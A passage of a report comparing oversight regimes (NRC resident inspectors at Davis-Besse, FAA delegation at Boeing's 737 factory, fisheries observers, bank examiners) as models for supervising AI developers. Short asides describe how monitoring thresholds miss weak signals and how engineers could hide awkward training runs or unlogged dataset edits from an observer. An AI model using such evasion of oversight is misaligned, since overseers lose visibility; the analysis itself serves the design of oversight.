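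The NRC already had results from tests that imitated a leaking nozzle. They showed that wet boric acid could remove about four inches of steel a year, at leak rates too small for the plant's instruments to measure. Few of the agency's staff knew of these results, and inspectors' training did not specifically cover this kind of corrosion. The NRC had an optional procedure for inspecting plants' acid control programmes, but inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. The agency cancelled it for lack of use in September 2001, six months before workers found the hole.

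Visiting specialists did no better than the residents. During the 2000 shutdown, a regional inspector watched tests on a weld at the edge of the reactor head in the same week that plant staff filmed heavy deposits on the head. The inspector also reviewed another condition report about acid on the head, judged the response appropriate, and later could not recall seeing anything unusual. In February 2001, a team checking how the plant handled its problems chose cases from a list of one-line summaries. The summary of report 2000-0782 mentioned only "boric acid leakage from the weep holes", which are small openings near the base of the head. The team did not select the full report, which gave the colour and quantity of the boric acid and included photographs. Nobody in the region had suggested that the team look at the leak.

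The plant's good reputation made this worse. Almost everyone the task force interviewed in the region had regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, so troubled plants got staff and attention first. For about a year from November 1998, as the symptoms multiplied, the plant had one resident inspector instead of two. For a time, the branch chief also oversaw another plant, which was shut down over safety problems.

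The numerical indicator gave no warning either, because it would have turned White only at 0.5 gallons a minute, half the legal limit. The leak had exceeded that rate in 1999, before the indicator existed, and never did so again. An AI developer's monitoring thresholds could fail in the same way if a fault produced many weak signals and no strong one. An embedded observer could notice that the signals were related, but would need time to think about them and a specialist to ask.

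The regulator was also slow to act once it had a specific reason for concern. In 2001, inspections at similar reactors found dangerous cracks in their nozzles, and the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its spring refuelling. The agency prepared an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002. According to the construction magazine ENR, the Inspector General concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern for FirstEnergy's finances, and the NRC's chairman sharply rejected the report. If the Inspector General was right, the leniency came from officials who are not subject to the seven-year limit. The NRC later fined the company more than $5 million, according to the agency's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

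### What residents find that visitors do not

Davis-Besse is only one case, and a famous failure, but the residents there did catch other problems. In December 1998 an NRC inspector questioned the plan for repairing a leaking valve because it did not include removing the insulation to look for corrosion. Workers then removed it and found a second leak around most of the valve's joint. The inspection report's summary praised the plant's efforts but left out the inspector's part, so the agency's later assessments drew on an account that made the plant look better than it was. In autumn 2000, a few months after the missed warning on the reactor head, the residents recorded that an operator had left a drain valve open, which disabled an emergency pump for about a week. NRC (2000) graded the finding Green.

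The best numbers come from the NRC's review of ten years of findings under its procedure for checking how plants identify and fix problems. King counted 972 findings, more than under any other procedure. Only 12 were White, and residents and regional inspectors made all of those during daily inspections or while following up selected problems. The large team that visited every two years made none of them. This is decent evidence for regular presence over occasional large visits, but it doesn't cleanly compare residents with visitors, because some of the inspectors who made the 12 findings came from regional offices. The sample is also small.

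The pandemic served as a rough natural experiment. Green findings fell to their lowest number in 2020, when the NRC's inspections were disrupted, and rose again as inspections recovered. The swing was much larger for problems that inspectors discovered than for those that became apparent by affecting equipment or operations. So inspectors probably do find problems that would otherwise stay hidden for a while. But most of these problems are minor, and the counts also depend on how strictly inspectors apply the threshold. The regions differed so much on this in 2013 that the agency retrained its staff.

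Counts of inspection findings leave out problems that everyone missed. Before March 2002, Davis-Besse had several Green findings, but none were about the leak or the boric acid.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required the NRC to make its inspections more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. The agency made its first large change that July. Inspectors now aim for the minimum number of samples in each procedure, whereas they had normally aimed for a number between the minimum and maximum.

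Larger cuts followed in 2026. In February the staff proposed reducing routine inspection at a typical site from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year, a 38% cut counting the 2025 change. Security and emergency planning would lose about half their inspection hours. The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March with some amendments, listed in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). The staff had wanted to abolish the team that checks how plants fix their problems. The commissioners kept it but reduced its visits to one every three years, and *Inspection Procedure Changes*, a slide deck by Obadina and Siwy, shows the team shrinking from four people to two. The commissioners also cut engineering inspections further than the staff had proposed, approving a 175-hour inspection every three years instead of every year. That averages 58 hours a year, down from 280.

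Every plant keeps its two resident inspectors, but their work changes. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that the NRC eliminated five of the residents' procedures and moved the most important parts into other procedures. Residents will spend some of the saved time helping with engineering, security and emergency inspections that specialists used to carry out. The NRC staff also recommended fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion.

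The threshold for a published finding has also risen. A violation must now have had an actual effect, such as an unplanned shutdown or a safety system out of action. Inspectors treat a violation that only reduces a safety margin as minor, but the plant must still correct it. The acid on Davis-Besse's reactor head would probably have counted as minor until someone saw the cavity, though the old criteria produced no finding about it either.

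The argument for the cuts is that plants have become safer while inspection has hardly changed. King reports that events that brought a reactor measurably closer to core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have run at about half the rate of the early 2000s. Over the same period, inspection hours fell by only 7%. Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the changes "right-size our oversight program." NEI, the industry's trade association, makes a similar case in *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* and points out that more than 1,200 hours a year remain and that the agency can add more at plants that do badly.

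Some of the objections come from within the NRC. The drawbacks its staff listed include hidden faults that smaller teams may miss and a possible delay in noticing early signs of decline. Region III, the office that oversees Davis-Besse, declined to concur with the proposal, and the agency has withheld the text of a formal dissent about the new threshold from the public. Before the commissioners voted, Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, compared the agency's direction with Japan before the Fukushima disaster, where a plant's owner inspected itself and overlooked safety problems (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). Her comparison fits the security drills, which plants will soon run themselves while the NRC observes (Nuclear News, 2026, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*), better than it fits the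 resident inspectors, who still work for the government.

Davis-Besse suggests a narrower worry about the reforms, which protect the residents' presence but cut back the specialists. The residents at Davis-Besse had plenty of access and information but lacked specialist knowledge and colleagues who would follow up on what they saw. The commissioners did order extra training for residents in their new subjects, which may help. But the NRC is also losing experienced people. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that 510 employees left in 16 months and 59 joined. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately assessed the combined effect of its reforms on safety.

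The agency plans to review the new programme by December 2028, and the commissioners said the agency could restore inspections if safety performance declined significantly. That safeguard works only if the decline shows up in the measurements. At Davis-Besse, the official leak indicator stayed Green until the plant shut down and workers found the hole.

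## Government and company-paid inspectors in aircraft factories

In US aircraft factories, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the government's inspecting. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, authorises them to make official findings on its behalf and sends a small number of its own inspectors to check on the factory. Delegation, as the FAA calls this, puts far more people close to the work than the two resident inspectors at a typical nuclear plant, but they are paid by the company they inspect.

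On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon because somebody in Boeing's factory had refitted the panel without its bolts. The accident seems to give some reason not to let a company inspect itself, but the evidence is mixed, since a government inspector must have approved this particular aircraft.

### How Boeing employees act for the government

The present system dates from FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), a rule that let the agency delegate a wider range of tasks to more organisations. A participating company sets up a unit of at least two of its staff. According to the Transportation Department Office of Inspector General's audit *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), members of Boeing's unit may do inspections, make engineering decisions about parts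 that depart from the approved design, and issue airworthiness certificates. Boeing cannot deliver an aircraft without an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the finished aircraft is safe to operate.

Boeing chooses the unit's members and pays their salaries. At companies that design aircraft, a federal statute, the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*, requires the FAA to approve or reject each new member within 30 days. The agency can withdraw its approval at any time. In delegated work, the members ultimately answer to the FAA, according to the law firm Adams and Reese's overview, *Organization Designation Authorization*. They follow a procedures manual that the agency has approved. The regulations in eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* also let the FAA inspect the company's premises and records at any time and end the authorisation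 for any reason.

The company must give unit members enough authority to do the job and keep their other duties from interfering with it. With *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020), a section of the U.S. Code, Congress made it unlawful for a supervisor at a maker of large airliners to harass or threaten a member to influence a finding, and added a penalty. But a member who is pressured must report it to an office inside the company, which investigates before passing the case to the government. The FAA's notice *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference with ODA Unit Members* (2022) was meant to give members a more direct line to the agency and ensure that they can talk to it freely.

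In practice, Boeing and the FAA handled these reports slowly. The auditors examined 34 allegations of undue pressure at Boeing. Until the company revised its manual in June 2023, it took almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation. Afterwards it did so within seven days, but still left out details that the agency needed. The FAA had closed 14 of the cases, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been open for more than 454 days on average. A member who complained about a manager might well have to keep working with that manager for a year.

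FAA managers told the auditors that pressure is most likely at the final inspection, the last step before delivery. Boeing used to be able to present an aircraft for inspection without notice, and the delivery schedule could leave the inspector too little time. When the FAA took over these inspections, it made Boeing schedule them. That rule would protect a company-paid inspector as well as a government one.

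In the 737 MAX case, pressure on Boeing's staff combined with incomplete disclosure to the FAA. Two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a new software system was later blamed, according to the Associated Press' *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy* (2026). The trade publication AirInsight reports that two congressional reports after the crashes described undue pressure on Boeing's engineers and production staff. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, although a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. Those misled were government officials, so ending delegation would not have solved that part of the problem.

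### A panel without its bolts

The panel that came off the MAX 9 is called a mid exit door plug. It is about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, and fills an opening in the fuselage that can hold an exit door in other versions of the aircraft. Twelve fittings stop it from moving outwards, provided that it doesn't slide up past them, and four bolts keep it from sliding up. The accident investigators' final report, NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), concludes that the bolts were in place when the fuselage left the supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, for Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board.)

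The table compares what happened in the factory with what staff entered in the official production records.

| September 2023 | What happened | Entry in the production records |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Boeing staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug | The fault, and an order to repair it |
| 6th | Boeing's inspectors found that the rivets had only a new coat of paint | A Spirit mechanic had entered them as replaced; Boeing recorded that they were not |
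| 18th | Somebody opened the plug, which meant taking out the bolts | None |
| 19th | Somebody closed the plug without the bolts, after the rivet repair | The rivet repair, but nothing about the plug |
| 20th | A Boeing inspector signed off the area without looking at the aircraft | Inspection complete |

Mechanics could not replace the rivets with the plug closed. Boeing allowed only its door team to open plugs, and they needed opening so rarely that one man with about 25 years' experience usually did it. He was on leave on 18 and 19 September. A team leader on duty on the 18th told investigators that he had never opened a plug and did not have the tools. Nobody from the door team was at work when somebody closed the plug on the evening of the 19th.

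Nobody who gave evidence said they knew who had opened or closed the plug, and Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days. Text messages helped investigators narrow down when the plug was closed to a period of about an hour and a half. One message included a photograph of the closed plug with three of the four bolt positions visible, all empty.

Boeing delivered the aircraft to Alaska Airlines at the end of October. Over the following weeks, vibration and flexing in normal flight probably moved the plug upwards by fractions of an inch. On 5 January, about six minutes after take-off from Portland, the plug slipped past the fittings and tore away at about 14,800 feet. Either of the two lower bolts would have held it. The crew landed safely, and eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries.

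### Checking the records and checking the aircraft

Boeing's rules required workers to create a removal record when they opened the plug. The record lists the steps for putting the part back and requires an inspector to check the result. Nobody created one, so the work was hidden from inspectors and they had no reason to look at the plug.

The inspector who signed off the area on 20 September told the NTSB that she had checked whether every step of the rivet repair had a signature. Each one did. By then wall panels covered the plug, so inspecting the aircraft might not have helped. Two weeks earlier, Boeing's inspectors had caught a false entry about the rivets by comparing it with the metal. An inspector who starts from the records can check the work they describe, but can't tell from them whether someone did other work without recording it.

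Searching the records after the accident had the same limitation, because it could only find openings that somebody had recorded. A review of Boeing's database found 62 openings or removals of such plugs since 2018, on 28 aircraft, all with removal records, but it couldn't show how many went unrecorded. The physical checks were more informative. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of this type, and inspections of 169 of them found all the bolts in place. This suggests that leaving the bolts out was probably very rare, though skipping the paperwork may have been more common.

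Boeing staff left evidence of the opening outside the official production records, in the Shipside Action Tracker, a messaging tool they used to chase delayed jobs. On 17 September one of them wrote that any removal would need a removal record first. At seven the next morning, someone wrote in the tracker that a mechanic was opening the door. Anyone who compared the tracker with the removal records would have noticed that a record was missing, but nobody was assigned to compare them. In AI training, an engineer might edit a dataset by hand and mention it only in a chat message. An observer who read the official training log but not the chat would miss the change.

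The removal instruction was part of the problem, and even Boeing executives described it as unwieldy. It ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times in ten years and sent out 12 alerts about it between 2020 and 2023.

Since the accident Boeing has revised the instruction again and now allows only staff with extra training to start a removal. Boeing and Spirit have also redesigned the plug. The new bolts stay hanging from short cords in plain view when removed. Workers cannot fit the wall panel until they have engaged an additional retaining device, which creates a hold point that does not depend on paperwork. In May 2025 Boeing still needed FAA certification for the design and expected to start fitting it to new aircraft in 2026.

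### Five inspectors and thousands of processes

While the aircraft was in Renton, the FAA had five inspectors assigned to the 737. In the year to September 2023, the agency completed 76 audits at the factory and recorded 68 suspected violations. None cited the removal instruction, although the FAA had dealt with 16 cases involving it since 2018. The NTSB concluded that the agency's audit planning and record systems could not identify repeated problems of this kind, and named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause of the accident. The agency also normally destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case, which made an old problem look newer than it was.

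The DOT Office of Inspector General had been auditing the same oversight since 2022. It found that the FAA had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when FAA policy required only 54. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and inspectors mostly chose among them based on their own experience and whatever was happening on the floor. They rarely came unannounced or outside the first shift from Monday to Friday. Boeing does some jobs only on later shifts, and somebody closed the Alaska Airlines plug on the second shift.

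The FAA's own records were incomplete too. Its audit database kept details of a process only when an inspector found a problem with it, so managers could not tell whether any other process had passed or had never been examined.

When inspectors found faults, they usually treated them as isolated. Of 107 violations concerning inspection and testing at the 737 factory, they classed three as systemic. One of the supposedly isolated faults was in work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft. This classification mattered because, in the cases the auditors examined, the FAA did not make Boeing look for the root cause of faults classed as isolated.

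Missing records are much easier to find when someone can list in advance which records should exist. When a factory starts making a part, Boeing requires a first article inspection, which is a full comparison of an early example with the design. The auditors asked for these reports for the seven fuselage sections of the 787. Only one section had a completed inspection, and it was the only one without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier first tried the inspection on its 534th section. The FAA manager overseeing 787 production did not know about the gap, but an outside auditor could find it with a list of sections and a request for documents. An auditor could not have listed in advance which plugs someone would decide to open.

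The FAA took over the final inspection from Boeing's unit in 2019 for the 737 MAX and in 2022 for the 787. In autumn 2023 only FAA employees could issue airworthiness certificates for these models, so one of them must have issued the certificate for the Alaska Airlines aircraft. By then a wall panel covered the place where the bolts were missing, so an inspector with no ties to Boeing could not have seen the problem any more easily than a Boeing employee.

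In August 2023, weeks before the rivet repair, FAA officials had asked to give the final inspection back to Boeing. The official who drafted the request cited a steady improvement in quality. The auditors analyzed the same official's data and found that the average number of problems per 737 inspection had risen by 0.091 a month between December 2020 and July 2023, or nearly three extra problems per aircraft over that period. Inspectors may have become better at finding faults, but that would not show that Boeing was making fewer. The FAA had done only three inspections of the 787. It could not produce any criteria for returning the authority, and the managers behind the request did not know about the open investigations into undue pressure.

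### More inspectors, then a return to delegation

After the accident, the FAA stopped Boeing from increasing production of the 737 MAX. It sent more inspectors to Renton and to Spirit's factory in Wichita, and began hiring more than 15 additional people. The inspectors examined critical points in production and joined daily and weekly quality activities. An audit of the 737 line found violations in manufacturing process control, parts handling and storage, and product control. The NTSB's account doesn't give the number of violations, so it's hard to say how much the extra inspectors contributed.

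Evidence about pressure in the factory was mixed. In September 2024 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) released documents suggesting that Boeing staff still felt pressure to put speed ahead of quality. Several production workers told the NTSB that there was pressure, but most did not consider it undue. The NTSB planned a wider survey of Boeing's safety culture, then dropped it after a seven-week strike because the results would no longer have reflected conditions in 2023.

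Alaska Airlines strengthened its own inspections of its aircraft, both while Boeing builds them and on delivery. Its position is close to that of a customer who wants to watch a model being trained. An airline's inspector has a strong interest in a sound product, but to catch the fault in the door plug, they too would have had to check it before the wall panel covered it.

Boeing regained part of its authority to issue certificates on 29 September 2025, when it and the FAA began issuing them in alternating weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2025). In July 2026 the FAA (2026) reported that its findings and Boeing's had been comparable over eight months, and it returned the authority for all new aircraft of both types from 20 July. The limit on 737 MAX production had by then risen from 38 a month to 47, according to the Associated Press.

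Having FAA and Boeing inspectors alternate weeks is a better test than the one the FAA relied on in 2023, because the two groups inspected similar aircraft from the same factory. But Boeing's inspectors presumably knew that the FAA would compare the two groups' results, and may have been more careful than they will be in a few years. The announcement gives no figures and no threshold at which the FAA would take the authority back. Comparing the two groups also reveals little about faults that neither can see in a finished aircraft.

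One argument for delegation is that the FAA has far fewer engineers than Boeing. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, says the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers. Historically, fewer than 100 of the 400 worked directly on Boeing. The people who understand a design best usually work for its manufacturer, and the agency could not easily hire enough of them. Boeing also reported about 63% of the nearly 1,100 violations the FAA recorded from 2021 to 2023. It had a reason to report them, since prompt disclosure can spare it a fine, but the government might never have found many of them by itself.

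The FAA adds that inspectors who no longer sign certificates can spend more time on earlier stages of production. The door plug accident supports this argument, because the missing bolts were visible only briefly and only on the factory floor. But the people who now sign instead must be willing to stop a delivery that their employer wants, and the same worry applies to evaluators paid by an AI company. The extra time will also achieve little if FAA inspectors still come mainly on weekday first shifts. The FAA accepted all 16 of the audit's recommendations, including a more structured way of choosing what to inspect, and set target dates as late as March 2028.

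## Observers on fishing vessels, and how crews behave without them

FAA inspectors came to Boeing's 737 factory mostly on weekday first shifts, and nobody measured how different the work was at other times. Fisheries scientists have spent decades trying to measure this kind of difference. Governments often put observers on only some fishing trips, but crews report their landings from every trip, so scientists can compare trips with and without an observer. Using one year of data from New England trawlers, researchers compared each vessel's trips with and without an observer and found that landings were 38% lower when one was aboard. They found no clear difference with other methods.

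### What observers record and who pays them

Crews throw back part of their catch because it is too small, unsaleable or illegal to keep. Nobody can weigh these discards at the dock, so an observer lives aboard for the trip and records what the crew catches, keeps and discards. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Gulf of St. Lawrence observer at sea program* says observers are there to check fishing activity independently and collect scientific data on the catch.

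New England groundfish are cod, haddock, flounder and other fish that live near the seabed. About 200 vessels fish for them, nearly all in cooperatives called sectors, whose members pool their quotas. *Evaluating the Observer Effect for the Northeast U.S. Groundfish Fishery* (Demarest, 2019) explains how observers' records affect those quotas. Scientists divide the weight of fish discarded on observed hauls by the weight kept, then multiply this rate by the weight that similar vessels in the same sector kept on unobserved trips. The estimated discards count against the sector's quota.

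US observers usually work for private companies that supply them to the fleet under government standards. According to *Dockside Monitoring*, a discussion paper by the New England fishery council's technical team, the industry pays for observers on the West Coast, where every trip in the trawl quota fishery carries one. In New England, the council proposed that vessels pay only the monitors' daily wages and the government pay for everything else. Federal regulators rejected this in 2013 because the law bars agencies from sharing payment of their obligations with private parties. Government lawyers later advised that the industry could pay for sampling and the government for administration.

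Dockside monitors in New England in 2010 and 2011 could not inspect a vessel's fish hold, mainly because of concerns about liability, so they could weigh what the crew unloaded but not check what was still aboard.

Observers are also the main source of evidence about illegal discarding, which gives some crews a reason to pressure them. NOAA's Office of Law Enforcement (2019) handled 12 reports of illegal discarding in this fishery in the 2017 and 2018 fishing years, eight of them from observers. It closed eight of the 12 cases for lack of evidence and issued one written warning. US law makes it an offence to assault, intimidate, sexually harass or bribe an observer. Counts of reported offences probably understate the problem, because an observer at sea depends on the crew for safety, and one who has taken a bribe has no reason to report it.

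### How trips get an observer

Officials in New England base the share of trips to observe on how many they need for a precise estimate. The precision target in NOAA Fisheries' *FY2019 Multispecies Sector ASM Requirements Summary* is a coefficient of variation of 30% or better for each fish stock, meaning the typical random error should be no more than 30% of the estimate. In 2010 this led to a target of 38% of trips, and observers covered 32%. By 2017 the target was 16% and coverage was 14%. In September 2018, *NOAA Report* (2018), from the environmental group EDF, put coverage at 6 or 7% against a target of 15%.

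This calculation assumes that observed trips resemble the rest. They may differ because the programme places observers on unrepresentative vessels or trips, which is called a deployment effect. If large offshore boats carry observers more often than small inshore ones, the records will overrepresent large boats even if no crew changes its behaviour. *The frequency and quantity of Alaskan groundfish catcher-vessel landings* (Faunce and Barbeaux, 2011) reports that crews in Alaska could decide, within limits, when and where to carry observers. In *Shark discards in selective and mixed-species pelagic longline fisheries*, the researchers placed an observer on whichever vessels had an opportunity and enough space.

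An observer effect is a change in behaviour caused by the observer's presence. With an observer aboard, a captain may avoid an area where unwanted fish are common, use different gear or come home early. Some of these changes are innocent, as when a captain shortens a trip only because carrying an observer can cost money.

Quotas can also give crews a financial reason to behave differently when no observer is aboard. New England crews must land every legal-sized fish of the species for which they have a quota, and a vessel without enough quota has to lease more. In 2015, Gulf of Maine cod sold for an average of $2.52 a pound at the dock, while the quota to land it cost about $2.05. Small cod sell for less, so a crew could lose money by landing them. Henry, Demarest and Errend (2019) estimated that crews would have been better off financially throwing back around a fifth of the Gulf of Maine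 cod they landed on unobserved trips from 2015 to 2017. The researchers could not count the fish that crews did throw back. With an observer aboard, illegal discarding risks a fine, and any recorded discards raise the discard rate that scientists apply to other vessels in the sector.

A workshop of the US National Observer Program judged that the hardest source of bias to address is crews changing their behaviour when an observer is aboard. It judged that crews are most likely to do this where bycatch quotas or similar rules reward it.

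### Why more observers may not help

The numbers in this example are invented. A fleet makes 1,000 trips and catches 10 tonnes on each. Observers go on 200 of the trips, chosen at random, and see crews discard 5% of the catch. On the other 800 trips, crews discard 15%.

The observed trips produce 100 tonnes of discards (5% of 2,000) and the unobserved trips produce 1,200 tonnes (15% of 8,000). The total is 1,300 tonnes, or 13% of the whole catch. The scientists know only the 5% rate, so they apply it to the whole catch and estimate 500 tonnes, which is 800 tonnes too low.

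Suppose also that the discard rate varies across observed trips with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The margin of error on the estimate, in percentage points, is then about 1.96 × 5 divided by the square root of the number of observed trips.

| Trips observed | Estimated discard rate | True discard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1,000 | 5%, plus or minus 0.7 points | 13% |
| 800 of 4,000 | 5%, plus or minus 0.3 points | 13% |
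| 400 of 1,000 | 5%, plus or minus 0.5 points | 11% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 5%, plus or minus 0.3 points | 7% |

With the same 20% coverage, a fleet four times as large would give a more precise estimate with the same error. Observing a larger share of trips narrows the gap, but only because more crews then behave as they do when watched. For the remaining trips, the estimate is still 5% when the true figure is 15%. A precision target like New England's would not reveal this error, since it measures only how much the observed trips differ from one another.

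### Measuring the difference

Nobody records what crews secretly discard on unobserved trips, so researchers compare observed and unobserved trips using things that crews always report, such as the weight of fish landed or the length of the trip. Duarte and Cadrin (2024), in *Review of methodologies for detecting an observer effect in commercial fisheries data*, tested the main methods for making this comparison. They simulated fleets of 100 vessels, with and without each bias, and then applied the methods to real landings by New England trawlers from April 2018 to March 2019. Observers covered 14% of those trips.

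The simplest method compares the average observed trip with the average unobserved one, but it cannot distinguish changes in crew behaviour from bias in which vessels get observers. Duarte and Cadrin simulated observers going more often to vessels with high or low catches, with no change in crew behaviour, and the comparison falsely indicated an observer effect at least 75% of the time.

Faunce and Barbeaux had used a better method in Alaska, which compares each vessel with itself. In simplified form, the model is

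log(landings) = *a* + *b* × observed + *v* + random variation

where "observed" is 1 with an observer aboard and 0 without, and *v* is the vessel's own usual level. A boat that always catches a lot has a high *v*, so sending it more observers does not distort *b* much. The percentage change on observed trips is e<sup>*b*</sup> − 1.

Benoît and Allard, who studied Canadian fisheries in 2009, went further and compared trips that the same vessel made close together in time. They looked for an observed trip between two unobserved ones and measured how much its landings differed from those of one of its neighbours. They did the same for three unobserved trips in a row, to learn how much a vessel's landings vary anyway. If the differences are larger when one of the trips has an observer, the observer is probably the reason. Duarte and Cadrin used a version of this method on the New England data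 and required the three trips to fall within 45 days, which limits the influence of the season.

| Method | Groundfish landings on observed trips, New England 2018–19 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Averages across the fleet | 15% higher | 5% lower to 34% higher |
| Each vessel compared with itself | 38% lower | 21% to 51% lower |
| Neighbouring trips by the same vessel | No difference | 4% lower to no difference |

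Only the 38% drop was statistically significant. Duarte and Cadrin suggest one possible way to reconcile the results. Vessels with high landings may have carried observers more often and landed less when they did, while other vessels fished as usual. The high landings of the frequently observed vessels would then raise the fleet average and hide the drop. The comparison of neighbouring trips would miss it too, because it leaves out consecutive observed trips, which are most common on those vessels. This explanation fits the numbers reasonably well, but the researchers included the real data to show how to interpret conflicting tests, not to settle whether crews changed their behaviour, so the 38% estimate is plausible but not established.

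If the only change crews made on observed trips was to stop discarding fish illegally, they would land more fish on those trips. They landed less, which suggests that they also fished for less time or in different places.

In Canada too, Benoît and Allard found significant observer effects in every fishery they reported on, where observers covered only about 6% of trips. They also found that observers went more often on trips with higher catches. Duarte and Cadrin judged from simulations that effects detectable at such low coverage were at least moderate, and probably larger than Benoît and Allard had estimated. In Alaska, Faunce and Barbeaux found a significant effect in two of five fisheries. The other three may have had effects too small for the test to detect.

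In 2019 the New England council asked four experts to review its own team's analyses. One analysis, by Demarest, used neighbouring trips to examine eight measures, including trip length, catch and revenue. Holland, Kerr and colleagues (2019), in *Peer Review Report for the Groundfish Plan Development Team Analyses*, concluded that crews behaved differently with an observer aboard and that official figures probably understated discards, though they could not say by how much. Observed trips brought in less fish and revenue, but they also differed in length from unobserved trips, which may explain part of the gap.

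Duarte (2026), in *Beyond the observer's gaze*, simulated crews that discarded less when watched but otherwise fished the same way. Several kinds of statistical model corrected well for uneven placement of observers, but all of them underestimated discards when crews changed their behaviour.

In 2021 the council raised the monitoring target to 100% of trips, counting both human observers and cameras. If coverage stops short of that, it may be hard to tell whether the increase has worked. Duarte and Cadrin describe a fishery where officials detect a 30% observer effect and raise coverage from 30% to 70% of trips. Comparing neighbouring trips works poorly at such high coverage because few unobserved trips remain. Officials could stop detecting the effect even though crews still behaved differently on the unobserved 30% of trips.

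### Cameras instead of people

Unlike a human observer, a camera doesn't need a bunk and can run on every trip. When it does, the crew has no unobserved trips on which to behave differently. The UK government plans to require cameras, sensors and GPS on large trawlers that catch mackerel, herring and other shoaling fish in English waters from November 2028, according to Defra's *New cameras and sensors to help protect fish stocks & marine life* (2026).

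Officials first tested the equipment on one volunteer vessel, the 118-metre Frank Bonefaas, for nearly 18 months. Defra called the trial a success but gave no figures for discards before and after the cameras went in. Reviewers used the footage to check catch documents, confirm that the crew kept all its catch, estimate unwanted catch and count encounters with sensitive species. According to News Anyway's *Defra to require large pelagic trawlers in English waters to carry cameras* (2026), government scientists and officials also joined a trip in June 2025 to help them interpret the footage. Phil Haslam, managing director of the vessel's operator, said that "fitting cameras is the easy bit" and that the focus now had to be on analysing the data.

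Cameras on volunteers' boats can bring back the deployment effect. *Knowing the fishery to know the bycatch* used ten years of footage from gillnet vessels to estimate how many porpoises drowned in their nets. It acknowledges that skippers who caught many porpoises may have stayed out of the project, which would make the estimates too low. The researchers doubted that those who joined had fished differently for a whole decade, because that would have cost them too much. This is a reasonable argument for watching the same people continuously for years, though it applies less well to changes that cost nothing.

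Some crews object to constant recording. Marketplace's *When fisheries monitoring raises surveillance concerns* (2026) reports that lower courts dismissed a Maine lobsterman's case against compulsory GPS tracking, and that the US Supreme Court recently declined to hear it. Disputes continue over what the equipment collects and who may see it.

### When the finding applies to other work

An observer effect is most likely when people know which work the observer will see, can easily do it differently, and gain by doing so. Fisheries offer some evidence for the last two conditions. Holland and colleagues noted that trawler crews can change their plans at short notice, while gillnet crews, whose nets are often already set when they leave port, have fewer options. In northern Peru, the crews of small shrimp trawlers fished illegally but probably had little to gain from hiding their discards. *Assessing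 discards in an illegal small-scale fishery using fisher-led reporting* found no significant difference between the discard rates that fishers and observers reported there over six months.

All three conditions could easily hold in AI training. If an observer follows one training run, engineers know which run it is and can move an awkward experiment to another with little effort. They have a reason to do so if the observer reports to a customer who could withhold payment. If the developer also chooses which run to open to the observer, much as Alaskan crews could choose when to carry one, the observer may see an unusually tidy run.

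Access to all runs would remove the difference between observed and unobserved work, at least for work the developer has declared. An observer with less time could pick records at random after the work is finished, so that engineers don't know in advance which ones to tidy up. Either approach could miss work that nobody recorded, as with Boeing's door plug.

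## Resident bank examiners, and proposals to supervise AI companies in the same way

The largest US banks have government examiners assigned to them all year, with access to nearly every record and employee. A fishing observer, by contrast, joins a boat for one trip and may not return for months, so the crew makes some trips unobserved. Several proposals for supervising AI companies are modeled on the bank arrangement. Economists have found fairly good evidence that it makes banks safer, but examiners have also noticed serious problems at a bank and failed to get them fixed in time.

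### What examiners can see and what they can order

Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter. The Federal Reserve supervises banks' parent companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most of the others. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking groups. The OCC keeps examiners in offices inside the largest national banks.

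US banking law gives OCC examiners the right to enter a bank, make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank," and question its officers under oath. They don't need a warrant or any suspicion that something is wrong.

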